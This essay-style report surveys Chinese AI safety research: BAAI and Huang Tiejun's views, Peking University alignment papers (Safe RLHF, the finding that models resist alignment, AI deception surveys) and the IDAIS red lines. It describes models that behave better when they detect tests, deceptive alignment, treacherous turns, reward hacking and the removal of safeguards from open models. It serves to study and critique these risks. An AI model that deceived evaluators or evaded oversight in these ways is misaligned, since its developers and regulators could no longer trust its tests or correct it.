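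Research also increased, from an average of six papers a month in the seven months from April 2023 to the nearly fifteen a month that *The State of AI Safety in China* counted. The forum may have helped, but there is no way to separate its effect from that of the British summit or of ChatGPT, which gave researchers a new kind of system to study. BAAI continued to bring Chinese and foreign scientists together. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names it as a partner in the second International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in Beijing in March 2024. Zhang Hongjiang and Huang both took part.

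### From chatbots to agents

News reports on the next two conferences focused on AI development. In June 2024, *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption* (Jiang, 2024) reported that BAAI, now headed by Wang Zhongyuan, had launched a set of open-source models and tools, and presented this as part of China's effort to advance despite American restrictions. *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (Beijing Daily, 2025) reported that the mayor of Beijing, speaking at the next year's opening ceremony, called AI a key technology of a new industrial revolution and Beijing the Chinese city with the most resources for AI innovation. These articles indicate what the institute and the city were eager to announce, but they are a poor guide to what researchers discussed in smaller sessions, because reporters tend to cover openings and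 product launches.

Meanwhile, Chinese researchers could now study deception in experiments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, from spring 2025, describes a Fudan University study of whether models behave better when they think someone is testing them. The researchers put models in situations that hinted at an evaluation, then read their written reasoning for signs that the models had noticed. More capable models were more likely to alter their behaviour to appear safe. The 2021 paper had predicted this problem for AGI, and the study found it in systems well short of AGI.

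Yao's emphasis also changed. In 2023 he warned about owners who hide their intentions behind programs. In June 2025, according to MIRI, he warned that large models themselves "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough, and he called for attention to existential risks.

By 2026 much of the discussion was about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as sending messages or running programs. An agent can act on its own mistakes, unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. A BAAI press release carried by Barchart (2026) lists AI safety among the themes of that year's conference, which drew more than 10,000 people in person and, by BAAI's count, over five million online. Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, gave an opening lecture on security and trust in agents. Huang discussed the risks of using agents on a large scale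 with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud-computing business.

A panel on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems, also discussed recursive self-improvement. The panel included Wang Zhongyuan, two Tsinghua professors and the head of the electronics company Xiaomi's model project. According to the press release, the participants agreed that self-evolving AI might become a catalyst for further advances. The 2021 paper had described the same process as a route to catastrophe. Some panellists may have raised doubts that the institute's publicists left out. But BAAI advertised the promise of self-improvement and not its danger, even though its own chairman had said that nobody could control it.

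### Huang's shields and spears

Huang made that remark in an interview at the same conference, which Zhidongxi published the next day as *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026) ("A 70-Minute Conversation with Huang Tiejun"). He called the self-evolution of AI "feasible but not controllable" (可行但不可控), then added that people should not exaggerate the danger. He has combined alarm and reassurance in this way since ChatGPT's release.

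Huang has said that AI is frightening because it learns almost everything and is thousands of times faster than people. In 2023 he pointed out that AI had already passed humans in some respects, since a language model has more general knowledge than any one person. The next year, after predicting that within two decades machines would be able to do anything humans can, he asked what would be left for humans to do.

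Logogram explains that Huang divides the risks into two kinds. Sudden risks, like the first atomic bomb, make people aware of the danger at once. Gradual ones, like pollution from chemical fertilisers, are hard to measure but can do great damage over time. He puts the large volume of poor-quality text from language models in the gradual category.

The division is useful for deciding what to monitor, but it is a poor fit for the worst case that Huang and his co-authors described in 2021. A system that cooperates until it is strong enough to resist would give no gradual signs of harm, or none that its developers recognised. When it did act, people would become aware of the danger, but they might no longer be able to do anything about it. The world had decades after 1945 to negotiate over nuclear weapons because the first bombs left governments and scientists able to respond.

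Huang's views on how to respond to AI risk have also shifted, or at least become harder to reconcile. He signed the 2023 letter that called for a pause, and in a mid-2025 interview he still spoke of it as a success, but he also said that the right response to risk was to speed up defences, not to slow down AI. When the interviewer asked whether pushing both capability and safety was contradictory, he replied that one shouldn't blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. The Chinese word for "contradiction", 矛盾 (*maodun*), combines the characters for spear and shield. It comes from a story about a merchant who boasted that his spear could pierce anything and that nothing could pierce his shield, but who had no answer when a bystander asked what would happen if he used one against the other.

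Logogram observes that a six-month pause would certainly interrupt the sharpening of the spear, though it may not blunt it. A more serious problem is that Huang's metaphor assumes a person is holding the spear. Better defences make sense against criminals who use AI to write malicious software, because defenders can use AI to find and repair the weaknesses first. They are less reassuring if the AI itself is the adversary, since defenders would then need either tools it can't outwit or a second AI they have better reason to trust. Huang's description of self-evolution as uncontrollable suggests that such a shield does not yet exist. If it doesn't, the case for slowing the spear's development is stronger than he allows.

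His support for open models raises a similar problem. When he introduced BAAI's new models at the 2023 conference, he said that no single institution or company should monopolise large models, and that countries and organisations should build the foundations together. This partly answers Yao's worry about the owners of machines, because a technology that anyone can run gives its original owner less power. But openness also weakens one of the shields that a developer would otherwise control, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

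Huang has called AGI the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation. He hopes it will help people deal with climate change and overcome the limits of their bodies, and that it will expand into space while humans watch over the earth. In June 2026, BAAI decorated its conference hall with a display about "100 kinds of relationship between humans and AI". Huang chose parents and children, as Ren Xiaoning (2026) reported in *智源黄铁军：人类与AI就是父母与孩子的关系* ("Humans and AI Are Parents and Children"). Huang told Zhidongxi that AI needs electricity and people need food, so the two might be able to coexist rationally.

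These are weak reasons for confidence. Two groups with different needs can still compete for the same resources. People need electricity as well as food, and both farms and power stations use land and water. The comparison with parents is better because it admits that the child may grow stronger than those who raised it. But a child usually shares its parents' biology and grows up among other people, so parents don't have to work out how to give it a conscience from nothing, which is roughly the task alignment researchers face. The guardian also has to want to protect us before its abilities become an advantage.

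### BAAI's own safety research

Logogram objects that BAAI produces little safety research. Huang recommends investing as much in responding to risks as in development, but doubts that society will.

BAAI has contributed to safety testing as well as hosting discussions about it. At the 2023 conference, Huang introduced FlagEval, a platform with more than 84,000 questions that tests models for accuracy, efficiency and robustness, the last of which is a recognised part of AI safety. In its account of the May 2024 summit in Seoul, Concordia AI listed a recent BAAI evaluation alongside safety tests from Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government-backed think tank. But a robustness score cannot show whether a model has hidden aims, which was the danger that Hinton and the 2021 paper emphasised.

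Concordia's 2024 survey is a limited guide to BAAI's work. To find the main Chinese groups in the field, Concordia looked at the last two or three authors of each paper, who usually direct the work, and counted a group if one of these people had at least three papers on frontier AI safety. The eight groups it honoured for their research belonged to universities, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, ByteDance and Shanghai AI Laboratory. This method favours a group with one prolific senior author over an institute with several people who have each written one or two papers. It may also credit a university with work by someone who, like Huang, holds a second post at BAAI.

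In its 2026 press release, BAAI claimed significant research breakthroughs over the past year in foundation models, agents, and the software and hardware they run on. It also reported more than 200 open-source models with over a billion downloads, and papers in *Nature* and *Science*. It mentioned safety as a topic of discussion at the conference but claimed no breakthrough in it. If BAAI had put a similar amount of effort into safety, its publicists would probably have mentioned the results.

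In BAAI's defence, an institute can affect a field without writing many of its papers. Logogram notes that people have called BAAI the "Whampoa Academy of AI", after the military school that trained many of China's leading officers in the 1920s. Jiang reports that several researchers who worked on its early language model, Wudao, now lead prominent start-ups. If the forum gets such people to take alignment seriously, it might matter more than a few extra papers from BAAI, because these people will decide how companies train and release their models. It is unclear whether the forum has done so. Hosting it also costs much less than the equal investment Huang recommends.

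In June 2026 BAAI released AREX, an agent that assists with research from the first literature survey to the final paper, according to Zheng Cuiying's (2026) *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* ("AI Evolves Faster as Agents Enter Practical Use"). AREX might help with alignment research, since an agent that can design experiments for physics or medicine could also design them for alignment. It could also help researchers build more capable AI, so its effect on safety will depend partly on which kind of research BAAI uses it for.

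## Alignment research at Peking University

Yang Yaodong, an assistant professor at Peking University, has also served as BAAI's chief scientist for the safety of large language models, according to *Yaodong Yang*, the Berggruen Institute's profile from his 2024–2025 fellowship there. His group's papers mostly name the university, but BAAI probably deserves some credit for them, though the profile doesn't indicate how much of the work BAAI supports.

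Yang studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and how several such programs interact. SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), a participant biography from a Singapore conference, lists value alignment for AGI among his laboratory's concerns. He has also led alignment work on Baichuan2, a Chinese company's language model, and on models developed in Hong Kong, so he has helped train commercial systems as well as study what can go wrong with them.

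### The 2023 survey

Four months after BAAI's forum, *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the whole field for beginners. Yang is the corresponding author, and Gao Wen, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on AGI, is listed last among the two dozen authors. Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI also contributed, as did researchers at Cambridge and two American universities.

The survey traces most failures to two causes that engineers can reproduce in small systems and, unlike the 2021 paper, explains the danger without appealing to "consciousness". In reward hacking, developers reward something easy to measure and the system scores well without doing what they wanted, as the program did when it closed complaints without answering them. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. For example, researchers trained an agent on the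 computer game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

It can be hard to tell the two apart. Suppose developers train a chatbot to be helpful and harmless, and it later gives a detailed answer to a dangerous question. Perhaps it learned the wrong goal, or perhaps the people who graded its training answers tended to reward detail and it is doing what they rewarded. The difference matters because developers would fix the first problem with more varied training examples and the second with better grading.

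Ji and colleagues also describe "double edge components", abilities that make a system both more useful and more dangerous. A system with situational awareness can understand what a user needs and ask for help when a task is beyond it, but it can also work out when deception would succeed. The same difficulty applies to Zeng Yi's case for more general AI.

### Four aims and a cycle

The survey sets out four aims for an aligned system, abbreviated as RICE. Robustness means that the system keeps pursuing the right objective in unfamiliar conditions and under attack. Interpretability means that people can understand its reasoning, which should be truthful and unconcealed. Controllability means that people can direct and correct it, and that it doesn't resist being shut down. Ethicality means that it upholds human norms and values. The survey treats all four as intermediate objectives toward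 matching human intentions and values.

The four aims can conflict, and they are listed in no particular order. For the manipulative owner Andrew Yao warned about, controllability favours obedience while ethicality favours refusal, and the four aims don't determine which should take priority.

Another difficulty with ethicality is that the survey asks systems to follow "global moral standards" but also cites the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre for the view that modern society has no unified standard of value. As a partial answer, the survey cites research by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaires in 20 countries identified ten values that people recognise across cultures. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because two people can both recognise security and freedom as values and still disagree about every case in which a government restricts one to protect the other.

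*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024), by another group of researchers, suggests going beyond interpretability to explainability. A system with a causal model of what its actions do could explain why it expected a plan to threaten a particular value. Such explanations would be useful, but people would still need a way to check that they were honest.

The other half of the framework is a cycle of "forward" and "backward" alignment. In forward alignment, developers train a system to meet a set of requirements, giving it feedback on its behaviour and preparing it for conditions that differ from those in training. In backward alignment, they test the trained system, try to understand how it works internally, and apply rules from governments, companies and outside auditors. They then revise the requirements and train again.

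The complaint-closing program shows how this might work. Its developers first train it to meet one requirement, which is to close complaints. In testing, they find that customers never got an answer. They add a requirement that each complaint receive a reply, retrain the program, and find that it now sends everyone the same useless paragraph. They then revise the requirement again, and each round removes a fault that they could see.

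This is sensible engineering, and roughly how people make most technologies safer, but it works only if people can see each failure and try again afterwards. A system capable of a "treacherous turn" would pass every round. Ji and colleagues discuss deceptive alignment, in which a system misleads its supervisors during training or testing, and they recommend interpretability partly because tests of behaviour can't detect such deception. *The State of AI Safety in China* found that alignment was the most common topic, but that Chinese researchers were doing relatively little work on the interpretability of frontier models in 2024.

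Most of the concepts in the survey come from Western work. The survey credits Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom for the argument that power would help AI systems achieve many different goals, and Nate Soares and colleagues for work on systems that accept correction. Its case for worrying about superintelligence comes from Richard Ngo. "Superalignment", which it mentions as a possible solution, was OpenAI's plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align more capable systems.

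The survey's own contribution is mainly to organise the field differently, without changing what it is about. Its four aims are designed to be broader than Anthropic's "helpful, honest and harmless". Its cycle replaces a popular Western division between outer alignment (whether the specified goal is the intended one) and inner alignment (whether the system pursues the specified goal). The survey cites complaints that researchers use those terms inconsistently. Its own categories correspond more closely to what developers do at each stage, and they include governance, which the older division leaves out.

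### How Safe RLHF works

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) addresses a conflict between helpfulness and safety that ordinary RLHF conceals. Workers who choose the better of two answers have to weigh how helpful each one is against how much harm it might do. In the paper's example, someone asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is more helpful because it provides well-organised instructions, while the other is safer because it refuses and mentions the legal risks. A worker who can give only one verdict must decide how much each consideration matters, and different workers will decide differently.

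Dai and colleagues therefore asked for separate judgments, using a procedure the group had developed for the *BeaverTails* dataset (2023). Workers first marked each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise. They then ranked the answers twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall verdict.

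The researchers trained two models on these judgments. The reward model scores helpfulness. Only the differences between its scores matter, because they determine the predicted probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. A lead of 0.5, for instance, corresponds to a probability of about 62 per cent. The cost model scores harm, and its zero point also has a meaning. The researchers used the safe and unsafe labels to push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. They needed this zero point to set a limit on how much harm to allow.

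The aim is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below that limit. Suppose that a language model can answer a question in two ways. Answer A has a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 1.0, and answer B has a reward of 1.5 and a cost of −0.5. A is more helpful but harmful. Training can combine the two scores by subtracting the cost, multiplied by a number λ (lambda), from the reward:

score = reward − λ × cost

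A then scores 2.0 − λ and B scores 1.5 + 0.5λ, where λ is the weight given to harm. If λ is zero, harm doesn't count and A wins by 2.0 to 1.5. The two answers tie when λ is 1/3, and B wins at any higher value. If λ is 1, B wins by 2.0 to 1.0.

Dai and colleagues adjust λ during training instead of keeping it fixed. If the model's average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and training favours answers like B more strongly. When the average falls below the limit, λ falls too, so the model doesn't become so cautious that it refuses everything. The researchers compared this method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one aim but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable one.

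Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but they couldn't guarantee this, so they limited the expected, or average, cost instead. In the invented example, a model that gave answer A a third of the time and answer B the rest of the time would have an average cost of exactly zero, so it would meet a limit of zero even though a third of its answers were harmful. Developers can set a stricter limit, such as −0.25, which would reduce A's share to a sixth. But limiting the average still does little to constrain the worst answer, which is what matters if the harm could be catastrophic.

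Other researchers have tried to improve on this method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one variant that requires a model to meet the safety limit with high statistical confidence, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model produces an answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also builds on the original formulation, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle both images and text. People still use and modify the method, even though the models in the 2023 experiments are now very old.

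### What the experiments showed

The researchers began with Alpaca-7B, a small model based on Meta's LLaMA, which readily gave both harmful and harmless answers. They put it through three rounds of Safe RLHF and named the final version Beaver-v3. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find questions that still produced harmful answers, and added those questions to the training.

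Workers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca's answers to the test questions to be harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. In direct comparisons, Beaver-v3 also scored 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, which corresponds to being preferred about nine times in ten. The model therefore did not become safe merely by refusing to answer, as critics of safety training usually object.

However, the group wrote many of the test questions itself, around the same 14 categories of harm that it had used in training. It also included a tenth of the questions from its attacks on the model. The drop from 53 to 2.45 per cent therefore shows that the model learned those categories well, but doesn't measure how often it would do harm in ordinary use. The experiments covered only single questions, so they don't show how the model would respond if somebody kept pressing for a harmful answer over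 a long conversation. The cost model correctly classified about 86 per cent of answers as safe or unsafe in the third round, down from 96 per cent in the first, possibly because the easy cases had gone.

Safe RLHF also shares the main weakness of ordinary RLHF, which is that workers can label only the harm they recognise. It reduces harmful content but is unlikely to reveal a model's hidden aims.

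The method also works the same way whatever the labels mean. If workers marked criticism of the Communist Party as harmful, training would reduce criticism of the Party, and a Western company could just as easily use the method to suppress complaints about its products. A technical method can therefore settle little about whose values a model should follow. Dai and colleagues, who released their data, warn of a cruder misuse, in which someone uses the data to train a model with the objectives reversed.

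### Why safety training comes undone

By 2024, researchers had found that a little further training can make a safe model unsafe, sometimes even when the new examples are harmless. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation. Developers pretrain a language model on a vast amount of text, then align it with a much smaller set of examples. The paper claims that later training disturbs what the model learned from the small set far more than what it learned from the large one, so the model drifts back towards its pretraining. The paper calls this property elasticity.

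Their theory relies on the close relationship between prediction and compression. A program that predicts the next word of a text well can store that text in less space, because it needs to record only the words it failed to predict. Ji and colleagues therefore treated a model as a compressor of all its training data and studied the effect of adding a small new dataset. They derived that the model's fit to each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the new examples would change the model's fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times more than its fit to the pretraining data.

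"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares pretraining and alignment training to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the stiff spring, which represents pretraining, stretches only slightly, while the weak one, which represents alignment training, stretches a lot. The word "resist" in the title can be read the same way. A spring resists being stretched without wanting to stay short, and the theory doesn't require a model to want to keep its old habits.

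The researchers tested two predictions. To test the first, which they call resistance, they saved copies of a model at three points during alignment training. They then trained an earlier copy on a later copy's answers (forward alignment) and a later copy on an earlier copy's answers (inverse alignment). If models resist alignment, inverse alignment should be easier and produce a lower training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the answers.

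The loss was lower going backwards than forwards in all 27 comparisons, which covered three datasets and three Llama models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The size of the difference varied greatly. In one comparison the losses were 0.2268 going backwards and 0.3229 going forwards, and in another they were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The result has another possible explanation, because loss depends partly on how predictable the answers are. If the earlier copies wrote simpler text, it would be easier to imitate, whether or not the model tended to return to its pretraining.

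The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained copies of Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones, and scored the results with the cost model from Safe RLHF. They also ran a version with positive and negative film reviews to check that the effect wasn't specific to safety. The models trained on the most safe examples were the safest at first, but they deteriorated fastest when the unsafe training began and ended up worse than the others. Ji and colleagues call this rebound. The higher starting point might explain why these models declined faster, but it doesn't explain why they finished lowest.

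Rebound was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. If this continued, alignment would become more fragile as developers built more capable systems. But the researchers tested size only on models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, which is too narrow a range for predictions about frontier AI. They acknowledge that they couldn't afford to examine the whole process of pretraining and alignment, and that their theory rests on an assumption about how the data are distributed. They state in the abstract that elasticity increases with model size, but I would give more weight to the limitations section, where they leave measuring this to future work.

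The experiments used ordinary fine-tuning on examples, so they don't show that a model trained with Safe RLHF would lose its improvement as quickly. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a low rate of harmful answers at release will last.

This is especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. Ji and colleagues call open release a double-edged sword. It lets more people find and fix faults, but if methods for undoing alignment improve, safeguards will become much easier to remove. This makes it harder to combine open models with stronger shields, as Huang Tiejun wants to do. Ji and colleagues hope for more robust alignment methods. They also mention removing harmful material before pretraining, which they consider effective but too expensive.

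### Deception and oversight

In 2025 the group turned to problems closer to the dangers that the 2021 paper had emphasised. In *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a model to evaluate its own reasoning as it went along, to flag and suppress deceptive strategies. On their test, this reduced deceptive behaviour by 43.8 per cent on average without making the model worse at its tasks.

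That still leaves more than half of the deceptive behaviour. The monitor belongs to the same model whose honesty is in doubt, so it may catch honest mistakes but is a poor defence against deliberate deception. The group has also explored weak-to-strong correction, in which a weaker model corrects the output of a stronger one. Concordia AI noted Yang's work on this in 2024. A separate corrector avoids the problem of a model checking itself, but it may miss whatever it is too weak to understand.

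In the group's most ambitious recent work, another survey called *AI Deception* (2025), Chen, Fang and colleagues try to define deception without deciding whether a machine can intend anything. By their definition, a system deceives if it gives someone a signal, the person forms a belief that differs from the system's own and acts reasonably on it, and the action benefits the system. The complaint-closing program seems to qualify, because it marks a complaint as closed, and its manager believes the customer got an answer and leaves the program running.

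But the definition compares the manager's belief with the program's belief, and it isn't clear that such a simple program believes anything. The definition no longer requires intention, but it still depends on another mental state. The paper's summary avoids this problem by using a different criterion, which is whether signals systematically produce false beliefs that benefit the system. That version is easier to test and seems better.

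The survey attributes deception to incentives, abilities and circumstances. A system must have something to gain from deceiving, be able to plan it, and encounter a trigger, such as a gap in supervision. Developers can intervene at any of these points by changing what they reward, restricting the tools a system can use, or testing it under pressure. Chen and colleagues also warn that countermeasures may make the problem worse, because training against detected deceptions leaves the undetected ones. The cycle in the 2023 survey has this weakness, which the group addresses directly here.

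Some of the paper's other claims go too far. According to an illustration's caption, deception is so bound up with advanced intelligence that developers can't remove it without damaging the system. Yet the paper concludes that honesty should be something a system can learn and people can verify. These claims can't both be true without a good deal of qualification. The group's own work on self-monitoring, which reduced deception without reducing accuracy, is also some evidence against the first claim. It is more plausible that capable systems can deceive more effectively, and that their developers will find it harder to be sure the deception has stopped.

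### Superintelligence and the comparison with the West

Yang's group treats superintelligence as a serious possibility. In the 2023 survey, Ji and colleagues wrote that there was a "non-trivial" chance that people would build superintelligent systems with large-scale, misaligned goals and lose control of humanity's future. They hoped that alignment methods would eventually work on systems smarter than humans. They also described the existential risks as conjectures and some of the dangerous abilities they listed as speculative. *AI Deception* covers "prospective superintelligence", and its most serious category of risk covers systems that conceal their capabilities and might then escape control.

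Yang's own expectations are harder to determine, since a paper with two dozen authors tends to state what all of them can accept. He also co-authored *Redefining Superalignment* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a different approach to superintelligence from the OpenAI plan mentioned in his survey. Co-authoring both papers is consistent with thinking that the problem is open.

Despite national competition over AI, the group's technical agenda largely overlaps with Western work, using the same concepts and often the same models. The senior advisers to *AI Deception* include Yao, Huang, Zhang Hongjiang and Zeng, as well as Robert Trager and Philip Torr of Oxford. *AI Deception* also thanks Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell for their comments, and one contributor lists both Peking University and Anthropic as affiliations.

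One difference is that Yang's group has put more of its own effort into training methods than into looking inside models, which is natural for specialists in reinforcement learning. The group also includes governance within alignment, while many Western researchers would treat it as a separate field. The most important difference may be access to models. The experiments in the Safe RLHF and elasticity papers used open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, whereas safety staff at a frontier developer can study its best systems before release. University researchers in America and Britain have much the same limitation. It matters most for work on deception, since a small model may be honest only because it is unable to deceive anyone.

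## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and their red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where some of the most senior computer scientists in China and the West work out what governments should require of AI developers. Andrew Yao and three colleagues started the meetings in October 2023, and the dialogues had produced five joint statements by April 2026.

### How the dialogues began

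Yao's fellow convenors were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. They first met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023. The participants published their statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Four of the nineteen signatories worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and BAAI's Zhang Hongjiang. The Safe AI Forum now runs the series. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own account, it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

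CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the statement in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories believed that AI might pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including copies of open models, and they wanted outside auditors to examine frontier developers. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also warned that "even aligned AI systems" could destabilise or disempower existing institutions. Yao had said something similar in June about the owners of machines.

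The Ditchley signatories proposed red lines but didn't say what they should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to immediately shut down every copy. This is feasible for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but nobody knows where all the copies of an open-weight model are.

The English and Chinese versions differ slightly. In English, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines. In Chinese, they must prove this to obtain the regulator's approval (批准), which sounds more like applying for a licence.

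### The five red lines

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. Thirteen Chinese participants signed the statement this time, more than half of the total. They included Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, Yang Yaodong and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. The chief executive of Zhipu, which develops language models, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also signed. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines and describes the list as incomplete.

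The first red line concerns autonomous replication or improvement. No system should be able to copy itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance." This would prohibit the uncontrolled recursive self-improvement that Huang and his co-authors feared in 2021, but not supervised self-improvement. That may explain why Wang Zhongyuan of BAAI could sign the statement and, two years later, join the panel that welcomed self-evolving AI. The condition also becomes weaker as developers automate their work, because people can approve large numbers of changes without reading them, which would still count as approval.

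The second red line, on power seeking, says that no system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence." Its scope depends on the word "unduly", which the signatories did not define. For example, an agent that rents extra computing capacity to finish a job has gained a little power, but its owner may approve.

Under the third red line, no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The main danger here is a person with bad intentions. To apply the rule, regulators would need a baseline, such as what the same person could do with a search engine and a good library.

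The fourth red line is that no AI system should be able to carry out, by itself, a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A system that only finds a weakness, which a criminal then exploits, would not cross this line, even if the attack caused the same harm.

The fifth line, deception, forbids a system from being able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. It doesn't forbid lying in general. The signatories needed this rule because any test for the other four works only if the system isn't hiding what it can do.

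The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception restrict what a system is able to do, so a model that could launch a devastating attack crosses the line even if it never launches one. The red line on power seeking restricts what a system actually does. A limit on abilities is stricter, and developers can in principle check it before release. A limit on actions lets developers keep a capable model, but they may not find out that it will cross the line until it does.

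The signatories also described how to enforce the lines. Each government would register models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability. Developers would have to use tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. An international audit would determine whether a country's regulations met a common standard, and access to global markets would depend on the result. But a country could pass an audit of its regulations without enforcing them. Losing foreign customers would also be a weak punishment for a government or company that wanted a dangerous system for its own use.

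Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines. On the second day, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.ai. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This is weak evidence that they supported the proposal, since the organisers wrote the account and officials can easily express enthusiasm to visiting Turing Award winners.

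### From red lines to safety cases

In May 2024 the journal *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. Yao was the third of its 25 authors, who also included Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. They argued that companies were racing to build systems that act autonomously, while only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. They repeated the demand that a third of research budgets go to safety.

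The article also proposed policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about when dangerous systems will arrive can still agree on how to respond if they arrive. For example, a minister who thinks AGI is fifty years away has little reason to oppose a rule he never expects to apply.

The third dialogue, held in Venice on 5–8 September 2024, developed a similar idea. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), which announced the results, describes the meeting as an effort to keep developers from crossing the Beijing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) adds early-warning thresholds, set so that a model should reach them before it reaches a red line. If the red line is substantial help with a biological weapon, for example,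 the threshold might be the ability to find mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures.

Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or release. The signatories explained that testing alone gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model, so they also wanted monitoring after release and automatic checks that would shut a model down if someone used it outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

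The statement's title uses the economic term "public good", which means something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the cost to the others. The Ditchley signatories had already used the phrase in English, but their Chinese text had only "common interest" (共同利益). In Venice they adopted the Chinese economic term, 公共产品, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) used it in its headline.

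Futurism, a technology news site, complained that the statement was clearer about what to do than about the risks. That seems a little unfair, because the Beijing statement had listed them. A more serious problem is that the Venice signatories admitted that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control such advanced systems. If so, developers can't yet write an honest safety case for them. Taken literally, the framework would halt every model above the thresholds until that science was developed, a consequence the signatories did not state.

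### Why verification is the weak point

If China and the United States both adopted the Venice framework, each would want to know what was running in the other's data centres. Seismographs in other countries can detect a nuclear test, but a data centre training a prohibited model looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors who could examine everything inside would learn trade secrets and might be able to steal the model.

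The Venice signatories asked governments and philanthropists to fund research on ways to verify claims without exposing secrets. They mentioned independent audits, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips. A chip might record how much computing it had done, so that inspectors could detect a large training run without seeing the model. But a country would have to trust whoever designed the chip, and inspectors would learn only the size of the training run, not what the resulting system might do.

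Finding out whether a model is safe requires tests, and the fifth red line exists because a model might deceive its testers. Fudan's study of models that behave better when they detect a likely evaluation suggests that this is already a practical problem. It also makes international verification harder, because a government that can't be sure its own country's models are safe has little chance of proving it to a rival.

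In *Science* and in the dialogues, Xue Lan and his colleagues treated safety as something rivals could share. Xue told Euronews (2025) that rival governments don't want nuclear "blow-ups" in each other's countries. This gives each side a good reason to want the other to be careful, but a weaker reason to open its own laboratories, since a government can want its rival's reactors to be safe and still refuse to let the rival's engineers into its own.

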